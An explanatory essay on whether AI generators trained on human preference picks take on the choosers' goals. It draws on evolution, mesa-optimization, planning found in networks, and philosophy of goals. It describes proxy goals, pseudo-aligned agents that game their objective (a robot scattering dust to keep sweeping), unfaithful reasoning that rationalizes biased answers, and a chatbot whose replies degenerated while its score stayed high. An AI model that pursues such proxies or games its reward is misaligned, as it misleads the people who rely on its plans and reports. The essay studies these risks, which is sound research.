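# Does a generator trained on human choices inherit the choosers' goals? The argument from evolution

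## How human choices are trained into a generator, and what is disputed

Developers commonly train AI systems on records of human choices. The system produces several answers to a request, a person marks the one they prefer, and training then makes similar answers more likely. The best-known version of this procedure, used for most language models, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way also adopts the goals behind those choices. The main argument for doubt comes from evolution. Natural selection also keeps some variants and drops others, but the humans it produced want sweetness, sex and status rather than the spread of their genes.

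Suppose a company uses an assistant to draft project plans. A manager describes a project, such as moving an office of forty people to a new building. The assistant proposes four plans, and the manager picks one. The company keeps the requests, proposals and picks, and after several thousand picks it trains the next version of the assistant on them. The new version's first proposals are more like the plans managers used to pick. Managers now compare two plans instead of four, and in time they may look at only one.

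The assistant is a generator, which is a trained model that produces candidate outputs, such as answers, plans or designs, for a given input. Its policy is its mapping from inputs to probabilities of outputs. For the office move, the policy might give probability 0.70 to a plan that moves everybody over one weekend and 0.05 to one that moves one team at a time. The selector is whatever determines which outputs or variants stay. The selector in this example is the manager, but it may also be a breeder, a scoring program or natural selection.

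Amortized selection means selecting once, during training, so that the model later directly produces what the selector would have picked. The word "amortized" comes from statistics, as Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains. Collecting good solutions and training a model to map problems onto them takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little, and the initial work is spread over many uses. The alternative is direct optimization, in which a system searches through options again for each problem, as a chess program does when it works through possible moves.

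Cost is often the reason for amortizing. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Generating many replies and keeping the best one multiplied the cost and delay of every turn. It also made live speech infeasible, because a selector needs complete replies before it can choose. The company therefore trained the selections into the chatbot's weights so that it could run without the selector. The selector was a model, not a person, and it predicted 39 signals of user behaviour, including whether the user comes back within a certain number of days.

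### From picks to a changed policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard steps. Training starts from an existing generator, the reference policy. For each request the developers draw two outputs from it, and a person marks the preferred one. The next step turns these marks into numbers. It assumes that every output y for a request x has a score r(x,y), and that the scores determine how probable each pick is:

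P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two plans with equal scores each win half the time. A plan with a one-point lead wins about 73% of comparisons, and one with a three-point lead wins about 95%. A second network, the reward model, learns to output the scores. Gradient descent changes this network's weights in small steps that reduce its training error, until its scores make the recorded picks as probable as possible.

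The picks do not fully determine the scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every plan for one request changes no comparison, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it does not change the resulting policy either. A single pick also shows only which plan a manager preferred, not by how much. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the strength of a preference is inferred indirectly, from how often one option wins. If managers choose C over A 95 times in 100, the model infers a gap of about three points, although no manager reported the size of the gap.

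*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls reducing a choice to one number a strong structural restriction. For example, a group of managers could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by majority vote, and no set of scores can reproduce that. When managers disagree, pooling their picks does not recover a neutral human preference, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The resulting score depends on whom the developers asked, which comparisons they showed and how they fitted the model. The fitted score, rather than any particular manager, then shapes the generator.

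The last step changes the policy. Training aims at a high average score but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy that strikes the best balance has an exact form:

π'(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π is the old policy, π' is the new one, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the parameter β as setting the penalty for moving away from the starting distribution.

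Suppose there are three plans for the office move and β = 1. Plan A moves everybody over one weekend, plan B does so over two, and plan C moves one team at a time.

| Plan | Old probability | Score | exp(score) | Old probability × exp(score) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 20.09 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

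The products add up to 2.38, which is Z(x). Plan C rises from one proposal in twenty to the most frequent of the three. Plan A is still as common as plan B, despite its lower score, because it was much more common at the start. With β = 10 the policy would hardly change (plan C would reach 0.06), and with β = 0.5 plan C would reach 0.89.

Repeating the training over successive versions of the assistant has the same effect as lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each starting from the result of the previous one, are equivalent to one round at β/k if the scores stay the same. Two rounds at β = 1 therefore bring plan C to 0.89, just as one round at β = 0.5 does.

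Because the rule only multiplies old probabilities, a plan with an old probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever its score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the result as "an effectively smaller candidate set". Real networks rarely assign an exact zero, but they can give a plan a probability so low that no manager ever sees it among the proposals.

A simpler variant skips the update rule and trains the generator to imitate the chosen outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls this rejection sampling and distinguishes it from best-of-N sampling, in which a selector picks the best of N candidates at run time and the model does not change. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given output. If a manager saw eight draws from the old policy and always chose the highest-scoring plan, they would pick A about 6% of the time,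 B 61% and C 34%. A generator trained to reproduce those picks would propose the plans at those rates without the manager. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes, one such round makes the generator only as good as best-of-N selection from its predecessor, and further improvement requires more rounds.

Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimization, lies between these. It uses both the chosen and the rejected output and needs no separate reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the generator ranks the two wrongly.

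### The same equation in evolutionary theory

Biologists use an equation of the same form. The replicator equation gives the share of each type in a population after one round of selection:

p_i' = p_i · w_i / w̄.

Here p_i is the current share of type i, w_i is its fitness (the average number of descendants each individual of the type leaves) and w̄ is the population's mean fitness. The shares of types with above-average fitness grow, and the shares of types with below-average fitness shrink. Replacing fitness with exp(r/β) and mean fitness with Z(x) gives the update rule. Plan C has a "fitness" of 20.09 in a population whose mean is 2.38, so its share rises from 0.05 to 0.42.

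The correspondence also covers Bayesian inference, the rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses given new evidence. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) showed that this rule is a special case of the replicator equation, with hypotheses as the types and the probability each gives to the evidence as its fitness. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matched the terms of the two fields, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) applied the Bayesian interpretation to language models, with the old policy as the prior belief and the scores as the evidence. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), GRPO, a current training method that compares several outputs for the same request with their group average, reduces to "pure selection" of the replicator type when the rewards contain no noise.

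The shared form has limits. The simplest replicator equation describes selection without mutation or sex. It changes the proportions of existing types but creates no new ones, and the population loses diversity as its average fitness rises. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) treats mutation as a separate addition. Fitness in nature may also depend on how common each type is, whereas the fitted score of a plan does not.

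In the generator's case, the types are plans, and the network that produces them is not a member of the population. Plans therefore correspond to organisms in the shared equation. The evolutionary argument for doubting that the generator inherits the choosers' goals instead compares the network to an organism, and the equation does not establish that comparison. In both cases, the equation includes only each type's share and success, so how a type works inside does not affect the result.

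### What the formula leaves out

The update rule treats each request separately, as if the generator kept a list of probabilities for every possible input, but a neural network uses one set of weights for all inputs. Changes that make team-by-team moves more probable for an office relocation therefore also alter, to some degree, what the assistant proposes for a software release or a staff reorganisation. The network may be unable to represent the ideal policy in the formula, and training only approximates it. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the usual algorithms also optimize substitutes for the exact objective.

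The gap is widest for requests unlike any in the record. The training distribution is the range of situations in which people produced and judged the outputs, and a distribution shift is a move outside that range. For a request outside it, the formula uses a score that no pick informed. If there is a separate reward model, it extrapolates the score, and the generator extrapolates the behaviour. How each does so depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some of the solutions that fit its data rather than others.

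The transfer can be uneven even in familiar situations. Zhu and colleagues trained the same selections into a model by several methods and tested the results on simulated conversations. Most methods that kept the model near its reference policy matched or beat the original selector on the predicted chance that a user would return, but other behaviour changed direction. Users' agreement with the chatbot counted in a reply's favour and rose under run-time selection, yet it fell in every trained model where it changed. Under one training method, the replies collapsed into a repeated filler token while the predicted return rate stayed high. The paper concludes that its procedure is "not a clean amortization of its teacher". The deployed version did improve retention in the live test with users, so the evidence suggests that the main effect carried over but the behavioural profile did so only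 in part.

### How much a pick conveys

Choosing one of n fixed candidates conveys at most log2 n bits of information, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. A manager who picks one of four plans supplies at most two bits. Ten thousand such picks supply at most 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, which is roughly a page of plain text.

Those bits don't record the managers' reasons. One manager may have rejected the weekend plan because of the overtime cost, another because the staff had complained about the last weekend move, and a third because the plan's first paragraph read carelessly, but all three rejections produce the same record. Reasons can be inferred only statistically, if the managers' picks across many different requests follow a pattern that one reason explains better than another.

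Networks have room for far more information than this. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates how much information training supplies when each answer gets one success-or-failure signal. In its example, ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. The smallest set of add-on weights the company trained had about three million parameters, and it learned as well as the full network.

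A few bits can still change a great deal. Mao and colleagues themselves note that one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that such signals work because every bit is relevant to success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is not. It adds that this works only when the required change is small relative to what the model can already do.

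Experiments by Mao and colleagues show how much the starting model contributes. They took two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers to arithmetic problems. They assigned rewards by coin toss, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. The rewards were random rather than chosen by people, but the result is a reason not to credit the selector with everything that changes during training. The generator was already capable of some of what appears after selection, and nearly any training signal might have brought it out.

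### The claim and the objection

One argument that such a generator carries human direction starts from the update rule. In that rule, π is the starting point, β and Z(x) favour no plan over another, and r comes from human picks. Plan C gained ground because managers preferred it. Had they preferred plan B, the assistant would now propose plan B more often. No one else's aims entered at the selection stage, and the starting point is largely human too, since language models first learn from text that people wrote. On this view, the direction in the assistant's proposals comes only from people, just as the content of a well-kept manual comes only from the staff who revised it.

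Conjecture extends the argument to inputs that nobody judged. A system that searches afresh for each problem can, with enough computing power, behave in ways that differ without limit from anything it did before. An amortized system repeats and generalizes what succeeded in training, so its behaviour in new situations is likely to stay near its past behaviour. The post concludes that developers might be able to imprint a general, fuzzy notion of human values on such a system. However, Conjecture names misgeneralization as the primary risk and allows that training might unintentionally produce a searching process inside the network. Some go further than Conjecture and hold that such a generator has no goals of its own that could conflict with human ones.

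A critic can accept the whole causal history and still deny the conclusion. Managers see and pick plans, not the computation that produced them. When a pick raises the probability of a plan, it strengthens whatever in the network led to that plan. One network might estimate which plan will get the office moved on time and at an acceptable cost, while another estimates which plan will look thorough to a manager with two minutes to read it. As long as the plans that look thorough are also the sound ones, both networks propose the same plans and receive the same picks. Looking thorough would then be a proxy goal, an objective that coincided with the selection standard during selection but differs from it. The difference would show only when a plan that looked thorough was not sound, possibly long after the managers had stopped comparing alternatives.

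Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this objection its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does no searching. A trained network may do no searching either, or it may be a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that searches among options according to an objective represented inside it. Its objective is then whatever training happened to find that worked well on the training inputs. After training, a network's outputs depend on its own workings and no longer on the standard that shaped those workings.

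Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues also use the evolutionary case. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, a measure of how well an organism's heritable traits are passed on through its own offspring and those of relatives, yet some people decide not to have children. They call this only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. That is appropriate at this stage, because the case shows that a selection process can produce a system with objectives other than the selection standard, but not how often this happens or whether it happens in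 training on human choices.

### Three things that might be inherited

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "inherit", which can refer to behaviour on familiar inputs, behaviour on new inputs, or an internal objective.

The update rule describes behaviour on familiar inputs. If managers regularly preferred gradual moves, the trained assistant should propose gradual moves for offices like those in the record. The company can check this easily by mixing proposals from the old and new versions and counting which ones managers pick. The Ash results suggest that inheritance in this sense does occur but is incomplete, and that a single summary measure can fail to show what was lost.

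The company may ask the assistant for a kind of plan the picks did not cover, such as one for evacuating a hospital, or for a project so long and technical that no manager can judge the plan by reading it. What the assistant proposes then depends on how the shared weights carry over to the new request. Conjecture argues that behaviour stays near past behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan can resemble approved plans in form and still be wrong for a hospital.

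An internal objective is what a system's own computation steers towards, as distinct from the standard used to select the system. A system may have no internal objective. Hubinger and colleagues stress that being an optimizer is a property of a system's internal structure and not of its input-output behaviour, so a record of good proposals cannot show whether a generator has an internal objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a system with no internal objective, such as a brick, has a behavioural objective in this sense.

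Success in one of these respects does not guarantee success in another. An assistant with no internal objective may write the hospital plan badly because it extrapolates poorly. One that aims to look thorough may write a good plan, if hospital plans that look thorough happen to be good. An assistant whose internal objective exactly matched the managers' could still write a poor plan because it knew too little about hospitals.

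## Whether a trained generator has goals of its own

The objection from evolution assumes that a generator has an internal objective, which may differ from what the choosers wanted. A generator without an objective does not pursue anything that conflicts with their aims. Whether a generator has an objective depends partly on what training produces inside the network and partly on what counts as having a goal.

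### Searching now or having learned earlier

A system that searches needs a standard by which to search, so the distinction between direct and amortized optimization bears on the question. Beren Millidge, who wrote the post for Conjecture, states it in the notation of statistical inference, where the task is to estimate an unknown θ from data x:

Direct: θ*(direct) = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) || p(x, θ)]

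Amortized: θ*(amortized) = argmin_φ E_p(D)[L(θ*, f_φ(x))]

"Argmin" means the value that makes the expression after it as small as possible. In the direct formula, the system searches for the θ whose distribution q is closest to p, a model of how the data and the unknown occur together. In the amortized formula, D is a set of data points with known solutions, and f_φ is a network with weights φ. Training searches for the weights that bring the network's answers closest, on average, to the known solutions.

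A commenter on the post pointed out that the amortized formula labels its result θ although the minimization yields weights, and proposed a more general pair:

Direct: g(x) = argmin_(y in A) L(y)

Amortized: g(x) = f_φ̂(x), where φ̂ = argmin_φ E_((x,y)~D)[L(y, f_φ(x))]

Here g(x) is the system's output for a request x, and A is the set of options it can evaluate. For the office move, a direct optimizer would go through possible schedules, estimate the cost and delay of each, and return the best. An amortized optimizer would compute a plan from the request without comparing any schedules, because the minimization ended before the manager typed the request. The loss L measures how bad a plan is in the direct formula, but how far a plan is from the recorded one in the amortized formula. An amortized assistant may therefore contain no estimate of cost or delay.

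Conjecture expects an amortized optimizer to stay close to its training data, partly because its competence on unfamiliar inputs depends on how well the network generalizes, and neural networks probably cannot generalize arbitrarily far. It also needs many examples. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortized one has to be trained on millions of games. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to a problem, but an amortized one would find only the most accurate estimate of what solutions look like, given its examples. The post gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The training data contain no such book, so improving the model would only make it better at producing what people today would speculate.

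Readers of the post disagreed about how much reassurance this offers. One replied that anything can be phrased as modelling a distribution, so the description does not make a system more benign. Another answered that the distinction is meaningful, since it rules out the textbook from 2100. A third pointed out that developers with more computing power would use it to generate more training experience. With enough exploration, the data would include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and removing them could be as hard as restricting the search.

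The most important reply about internal objectives is that the amortized formula describes how training finds the weights, not what the network f_φ computes with them. For some problems, the best way to reproduce good solutions may be to search for them, so training could produce a network that searches. Such a network would be a direct optimizer, essentially what Conjecture's readers, following Hubinger and colleagues, call a mesa-optimizer. One reader complained that the post drew conclusions about the safety of amortized systems but mentioned this possibility only in a postscript.

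According to the postscript, this is possible, but current architectures make it difficult. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, without loops or support for branching. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that a very wide range of networks without loops is possible. Another suggested that large networks may instead have learned rules of thumb that make their behaviour look goal-directed without any search. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, so researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks.

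### Planning that training produced

The most detailed evidence comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent was trained on rewards over 250 million moves and was given neither a planning procedure nor an explicit model of the game. But its network contains loops and processes each position three times before the agent moves.

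Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers examined, routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists largely of such examples.

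The researchers then altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. During play, they added the patterns their probes had learned to the network's activity, so that the network represented the short route as one the agent would never use and the long route as the one it would enter. In 200 levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes, it solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so in 28 to 34% of cases. In another 200 levels, where the agent had to push a box the long way round, the rates were 56 to 81% with the learned patterns and 4 to 32% with random ones.

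When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra rounds of computation, the plans that the probes recovered became more accurate over those rounds. They also compared versions of the agent from the first 50 million moves of training, and found that it began to solve additional levels with extra time only once its internal plans had become reasonably accurate.

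This is good evidence that training on rewards can produce a search process that the developers did not write. The network has loops, which limits what this shows about language models, although Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a network without loops. The plans moved boxes to targets, as solving the puzzle requires, and the experiments did not test for a conflict with the selection standard. The paper leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

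Early studies of planning in language models mostly showed that researchers could predict later words from a model's internal activity. Stronger evidence came from experiments that altered this activity while a model wrote rhyming couplets. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line that compared hunger to a starving rabbit. Activity corresponding to "rabbit" was already present at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the second line with "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, so that hunger was described as a powerful habit. Maar and colleagues object that this evidence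 consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot re-examine.

They therefore tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they measured how a model's average activity differed between first lines ending in one sound and first lines ending in the other. They added this difference at a single token while the model was working on a new couplet. Most models then ended the second line on the new sound about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme. To test whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme, they removed its last word and had the model fill it in without the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and occurs in models as small as 1 billion parameters.

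Two other papers set stricter conditions and found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. Predicting a model's later output from its internal activity is not enough, because a system that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable but has no need to plan. In their simplest test, a model had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Of the five Qwen-3 models they studied, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was right in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". Removing the internal features for the later word made these answers worse, and amplifying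 them fivefold corrected many of the failures. In couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they seldom chose the preceding words to lead to it.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break, where the Anthropic researchers had found the planned word. They copied a model's internal activity from a prompt with one rhyme into a prompt with another. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break produced the first prompt's rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, though with only five pairs of prompts, the uncertainty range was 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although a probe could detect the coming rhyme in the activity there. Those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

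This result affects how to read the steering experiments. Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break or at the last word before it, whichever worked better. Intervening at the last word may do little more than change the word the model has to rhyme with, and that effect would not require a plan. Their test with the last word missing avoids this problem but does not identify the mechanism. The safest conclusion is that some language models prepare for words they have not yet written, and that this ability grows with model size. Larger models than these may well plan further ahead.

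Even a clear case of rhyme planning is not enough to support the objection, because the prompt sets the rhyme and the target matters for only one line. An assistant with a proxy goal, such as looking thorough, would apply the same standard from one request to the next. None of these experiments tested for such a lasting objective.

### Search in written reasoning

Many current language models search more visibly. Developers train them to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that precedes the answer. Each token the model writes is added to the input for the next pass through the network. A single pass has a fixed length, but a chain of a thousand tokens uses a thousand passes, and each can build on earlier results. Given the office move, such a model might draft a weekend plan, find that the lifts cannot carry all the furniture in two days, and reconsider the schedule. It is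 then comparing options at the time of use. Bush and colleagues mention a related example, DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement learning that corrects itself as it reasons.

Conjecture's post predates these models, but a footnote describes chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization. One commenter had noticed that GPT-4 wrote better code when it wrote out a plan first. The commenter inferred that the model could not explore a long tree of possibilities internally, but could do similar work by reading its own output.

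Written reasoning removes much of the architectural obstacle that Conjecture relied on, and it also weakens the argument that behaviour stays near the training data. Each step may resemble text in that data, but a plan produced by hundreds of proposals and corrections may resemble none of it. More computing time can then take the system further from its past behaviour, as it can for a chess program.

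Part of the argument still holds, because the network still generates and evaluates the proposals. If it never proposes moving one team at a time, or cannot recognize it as a good plan, a longer search may not help. Conjecture itself expected advanced systems to be mostly amortized hybrids, and gave the Go program AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, but a trained network suggests where to start and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

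In such a hybrid, an error in the learned standard the system uses to judge its own drafts can do more damage when the system searches for longer. Suppose the assistant learned from the managers' picks to prefer plans that look thorough. If it answers at once, its plan will look about as thorough as those in the record, but if it compares fifty drafts, it will return the one that looks most thorough, and the impressive detail in that plan may hide a mistake.

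People can read a chain of thought, which makes this search easier to inspect than hidden planning, but the text does not always accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models frequently wrote reasoning that justified those answers. In such cases the conclusion came before the reasoning, so what looks like a search is a rationalization.

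Developers can also put the search outside the network, as one of Conjecture's commenters expected. A company could write a program that has the assistant produce fifty plans, score them and improve the best one. The company itself would then have chosen the search's objective, although the scores would still depend on what the assistant had learned.

### What counts as having a goal

In the discussion of mesa-optimizers, a goal is an objective that is represented inside the system and guides its search. On this definition, a generator that works entirely by rules of thumb has no goal, however purposeful its proposals appear. The Sokoban experiments indicate how researchers could find evidence of such a goal, by identifying a representation, changing it and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Bush and colleagues found the agent's plans this way, but finding the objective by which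 a system ranks its plans is a further step.

Other philosophical theories are based on a system's history. Ruth Millikan used histories of selection and learning to explain what makes a representation correct or incorrect. A mainstream view in the philosophy of biology is that an organ's function is the activity natural selection favoured it for. The heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that fails to pump still has that function but performs it badly. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies this idea to trained networks. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects, and those combinations thereby acquire the function of producing those effects.

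If function is what matters, the claim that the office assistant carries human direction is nearly true by definition. The managers' picks determined what training preserved, so the function of what it preserved is to produce plans that managers would pick. No later behaviour could refute this, because an assistant that writes a useless evacuation plan for a hospital has malfunctioned, as a failing heart does, but still has that function. People can use the assistant's history to judge that the plan failed, but not to predict whether it would. The history also doesn't settle whether the picks favoured sound plans or plans that looked sound.

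Butlin argues that having goals requires more than having a function. He compares AlexNet, a network that labels images, with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the score. AlexNet has the function of labelling images correctly, but its labels do not affect which image comes next. DQN's actions affect what happens next in the game, and its learning method credits a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. DQN can therefore learn to make a move that gains nothing immediately but leads to a high score later. For Butlin, a system has goals only if its learning was sensitive to consequences in this way, which rules out models trained only to predict the next word.

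The office assistant is harder to classify. If each output is a whole plan and the process ends with the manager's pick, its training resembles what Butlin calls a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system learns which option brings the most reward but its choices do not affect the situation it faces next. He concludes that such systems are not generally agents and so, on his account, have no goals. If each output is a single token, however, it changes the input for the next one, and the reward depends on the complete sequence. Reinforcement learning from human picks then seems to meet his condition.

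If a system's goals depend on its history, knowing whether it has them also does little to help predict its behaviour. Butlin considers a system that learns by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does. He holds that the copy is not an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to consequences. If the copy is perfect, the two systems behave identically in every new situation, so knowing that only one has goals cannot help anyone predict what either will do. This is not a fault in Butlin's theory, which he offers as an account of agency, but knowing whether a generator has goals in his sense cannot settle how it will handle unfamiliar requests.

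The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having that goal, along with suitable beliefs, whatever its internal workings. A chess player can anticipate a program's moves by assuming that it is trying to win, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett's test resembles the behavioural objective of Hubinger and colleagues, but it excludes their brick, because treating a brick as if it wanted to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

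Unlike a function fixed by history, a goal in Dennett's sense supports predictions about new requests, and these can be wrong. A company that treats its assistant as trying to get people moved safely and on time will expect a workable evacuation plan for the hospital. If it treats the assistant as trying to look thorough, it will expect a long, orderly document that may or may not work. Both descriptions fit the assistant's record on office moves equally well.

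The objection therefore does not require proof that the assistant represents an objective. It requires only that, once the requests change, some description other than "produces what the managers want" better predicts the assistant's proposals. Whether the assistant represents an objective still affects how serious the failure would be. An assistant that follows rules of thumb would repeat habits that no longer suit the situation, whereas one that searches for ways to meet an objective could find new and effective ways to reach a result that nobody wanted.

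## Why the same choices fit different goals

Underdetermination is the condition in which several internal objectives fit all the observed selections equally well, as soundness and the look of thoroughness both fit the record of office moves. It arises because training scores what a network does and not the objective behind it. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E(O_base(π_θ)), where

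π_θ = argmax_π E(O_mesa(π | θ)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π_θ for the policy of a network with those weights, and E for an average over situations. Argmax is like argmin but picks the input that gives the largest value. O_base, the base objective, is the standard that training uses to select the weights. For the office assistant, it is essentially the score that the developers fitted to the managers' picks. O_mesa, the mesa-objective, is the internal objective of a network that searches.

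In the first line, training chooses the weights whose policy scores best on O_base. In the second, the network chooses the policy that scores best on O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear in the first line, so it can affect training only through the policy it leads to.

The second line makes the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy for its objective. A network that follows rules of thumb has no O_mesa, but the first line still applies to it. Training cannot distinguish between two sets of habits that produce the same plans.

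Hubinger and colleagues separate two ways in which the result can differ from what people wanted. Outer alignment is the match between the base objective and the developers' intentions. The office assistant could fail here if the managers' picks are a poor measure of whether a move will work. Inner alignment is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the assistant could fail here if it aims at something other than the picks.

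### Ways to score well with a different objective

A network is pseudo-aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all the data it may receive later. Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory explains when this happens, but they describe several forms, mostly using a cleaning robot as the example.

In proxy alignment, the robot pursues something causally connected to cleanliness. One version is side-effect alignment, in which pursuing the mesa-objective happens to increase the base objective. A robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean floors in training, but if it later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust so it can keep sweeping. Another version is instrumental alignment, in which increasing the base objective is a means to the mesa-objective. A robot that maximizes the dust in its vacuum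 cleaner will clean the floor while the floor is the easiest source of dust, but it may later vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

These are special cases of a wider pattern, in which some factor X increases both objectives during training. For the office assistant, X could be attention to detail. Working out the order in which the teams move makes a plan more likely to succeed and makes it look more thorough. An assistant that aims to make its plans look thorough would therefore attend to detail, and its plans would usually work.

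Approximate alignment arises when the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. Even its best copy contains some error, which may matter in unfamiliar situations. For example, an assistant might have a rough measure of disruption that works for offices of forty people but not for a hospital.

In suboptimality alignment, the network behaves well because it makes a mistake. Suppose a robot aims to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It will clean diligently until it learns otherwise, and then stop. Here, unlike in approximate alignment, making the network more capable can make its behaviour worse.

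### Three objectives with one record

The office assistant's objective could be to serve the user's aim, to produce what the user will pick, or to propose plans that resemble past picks. The table shows invented scores, from 0 to 10, for some plans on each objective. The hospital administrator who reads the last three plans doesn't know that the lifts stop during a fire alarm.

| Request | Plan | Serves the user's aim | User would pick it | Resembles past picks |
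|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office move | A: everybody in one weekend | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Office move | B: everybody over two weekends | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Office move | C: one team at a time | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hospital evacuation | D: intensive care first, by the stairs, with a long equipment list | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Hospital evacuation | E: everybody by lift within forty minutes | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Hospital evacuation | F: one ward per week | 1 | 1 | 9 |

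All three objectives rank plan C first, so we can't tell them apart from any number of similar office moves. For the hospital, they lead to three different plans. An assistant that serves the user's aim proposes D, even though the administrator finds it confusing. One that predicts which plan will be picked proposes E, and one that copies past picks proposes F, which even the administrator would reject.

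The three objectives fit the record equally well only if the managers judged every recorded plan correctly. If a manager once picked an attractive plan that later failed, the objective of producing what the user will pick fits the record best. This objective is closest to O_base, since the developers fitted their score to the managers' picks rather than to successful moves. An assistant that adopted the selection standard perfectly would therefore propose plan E.

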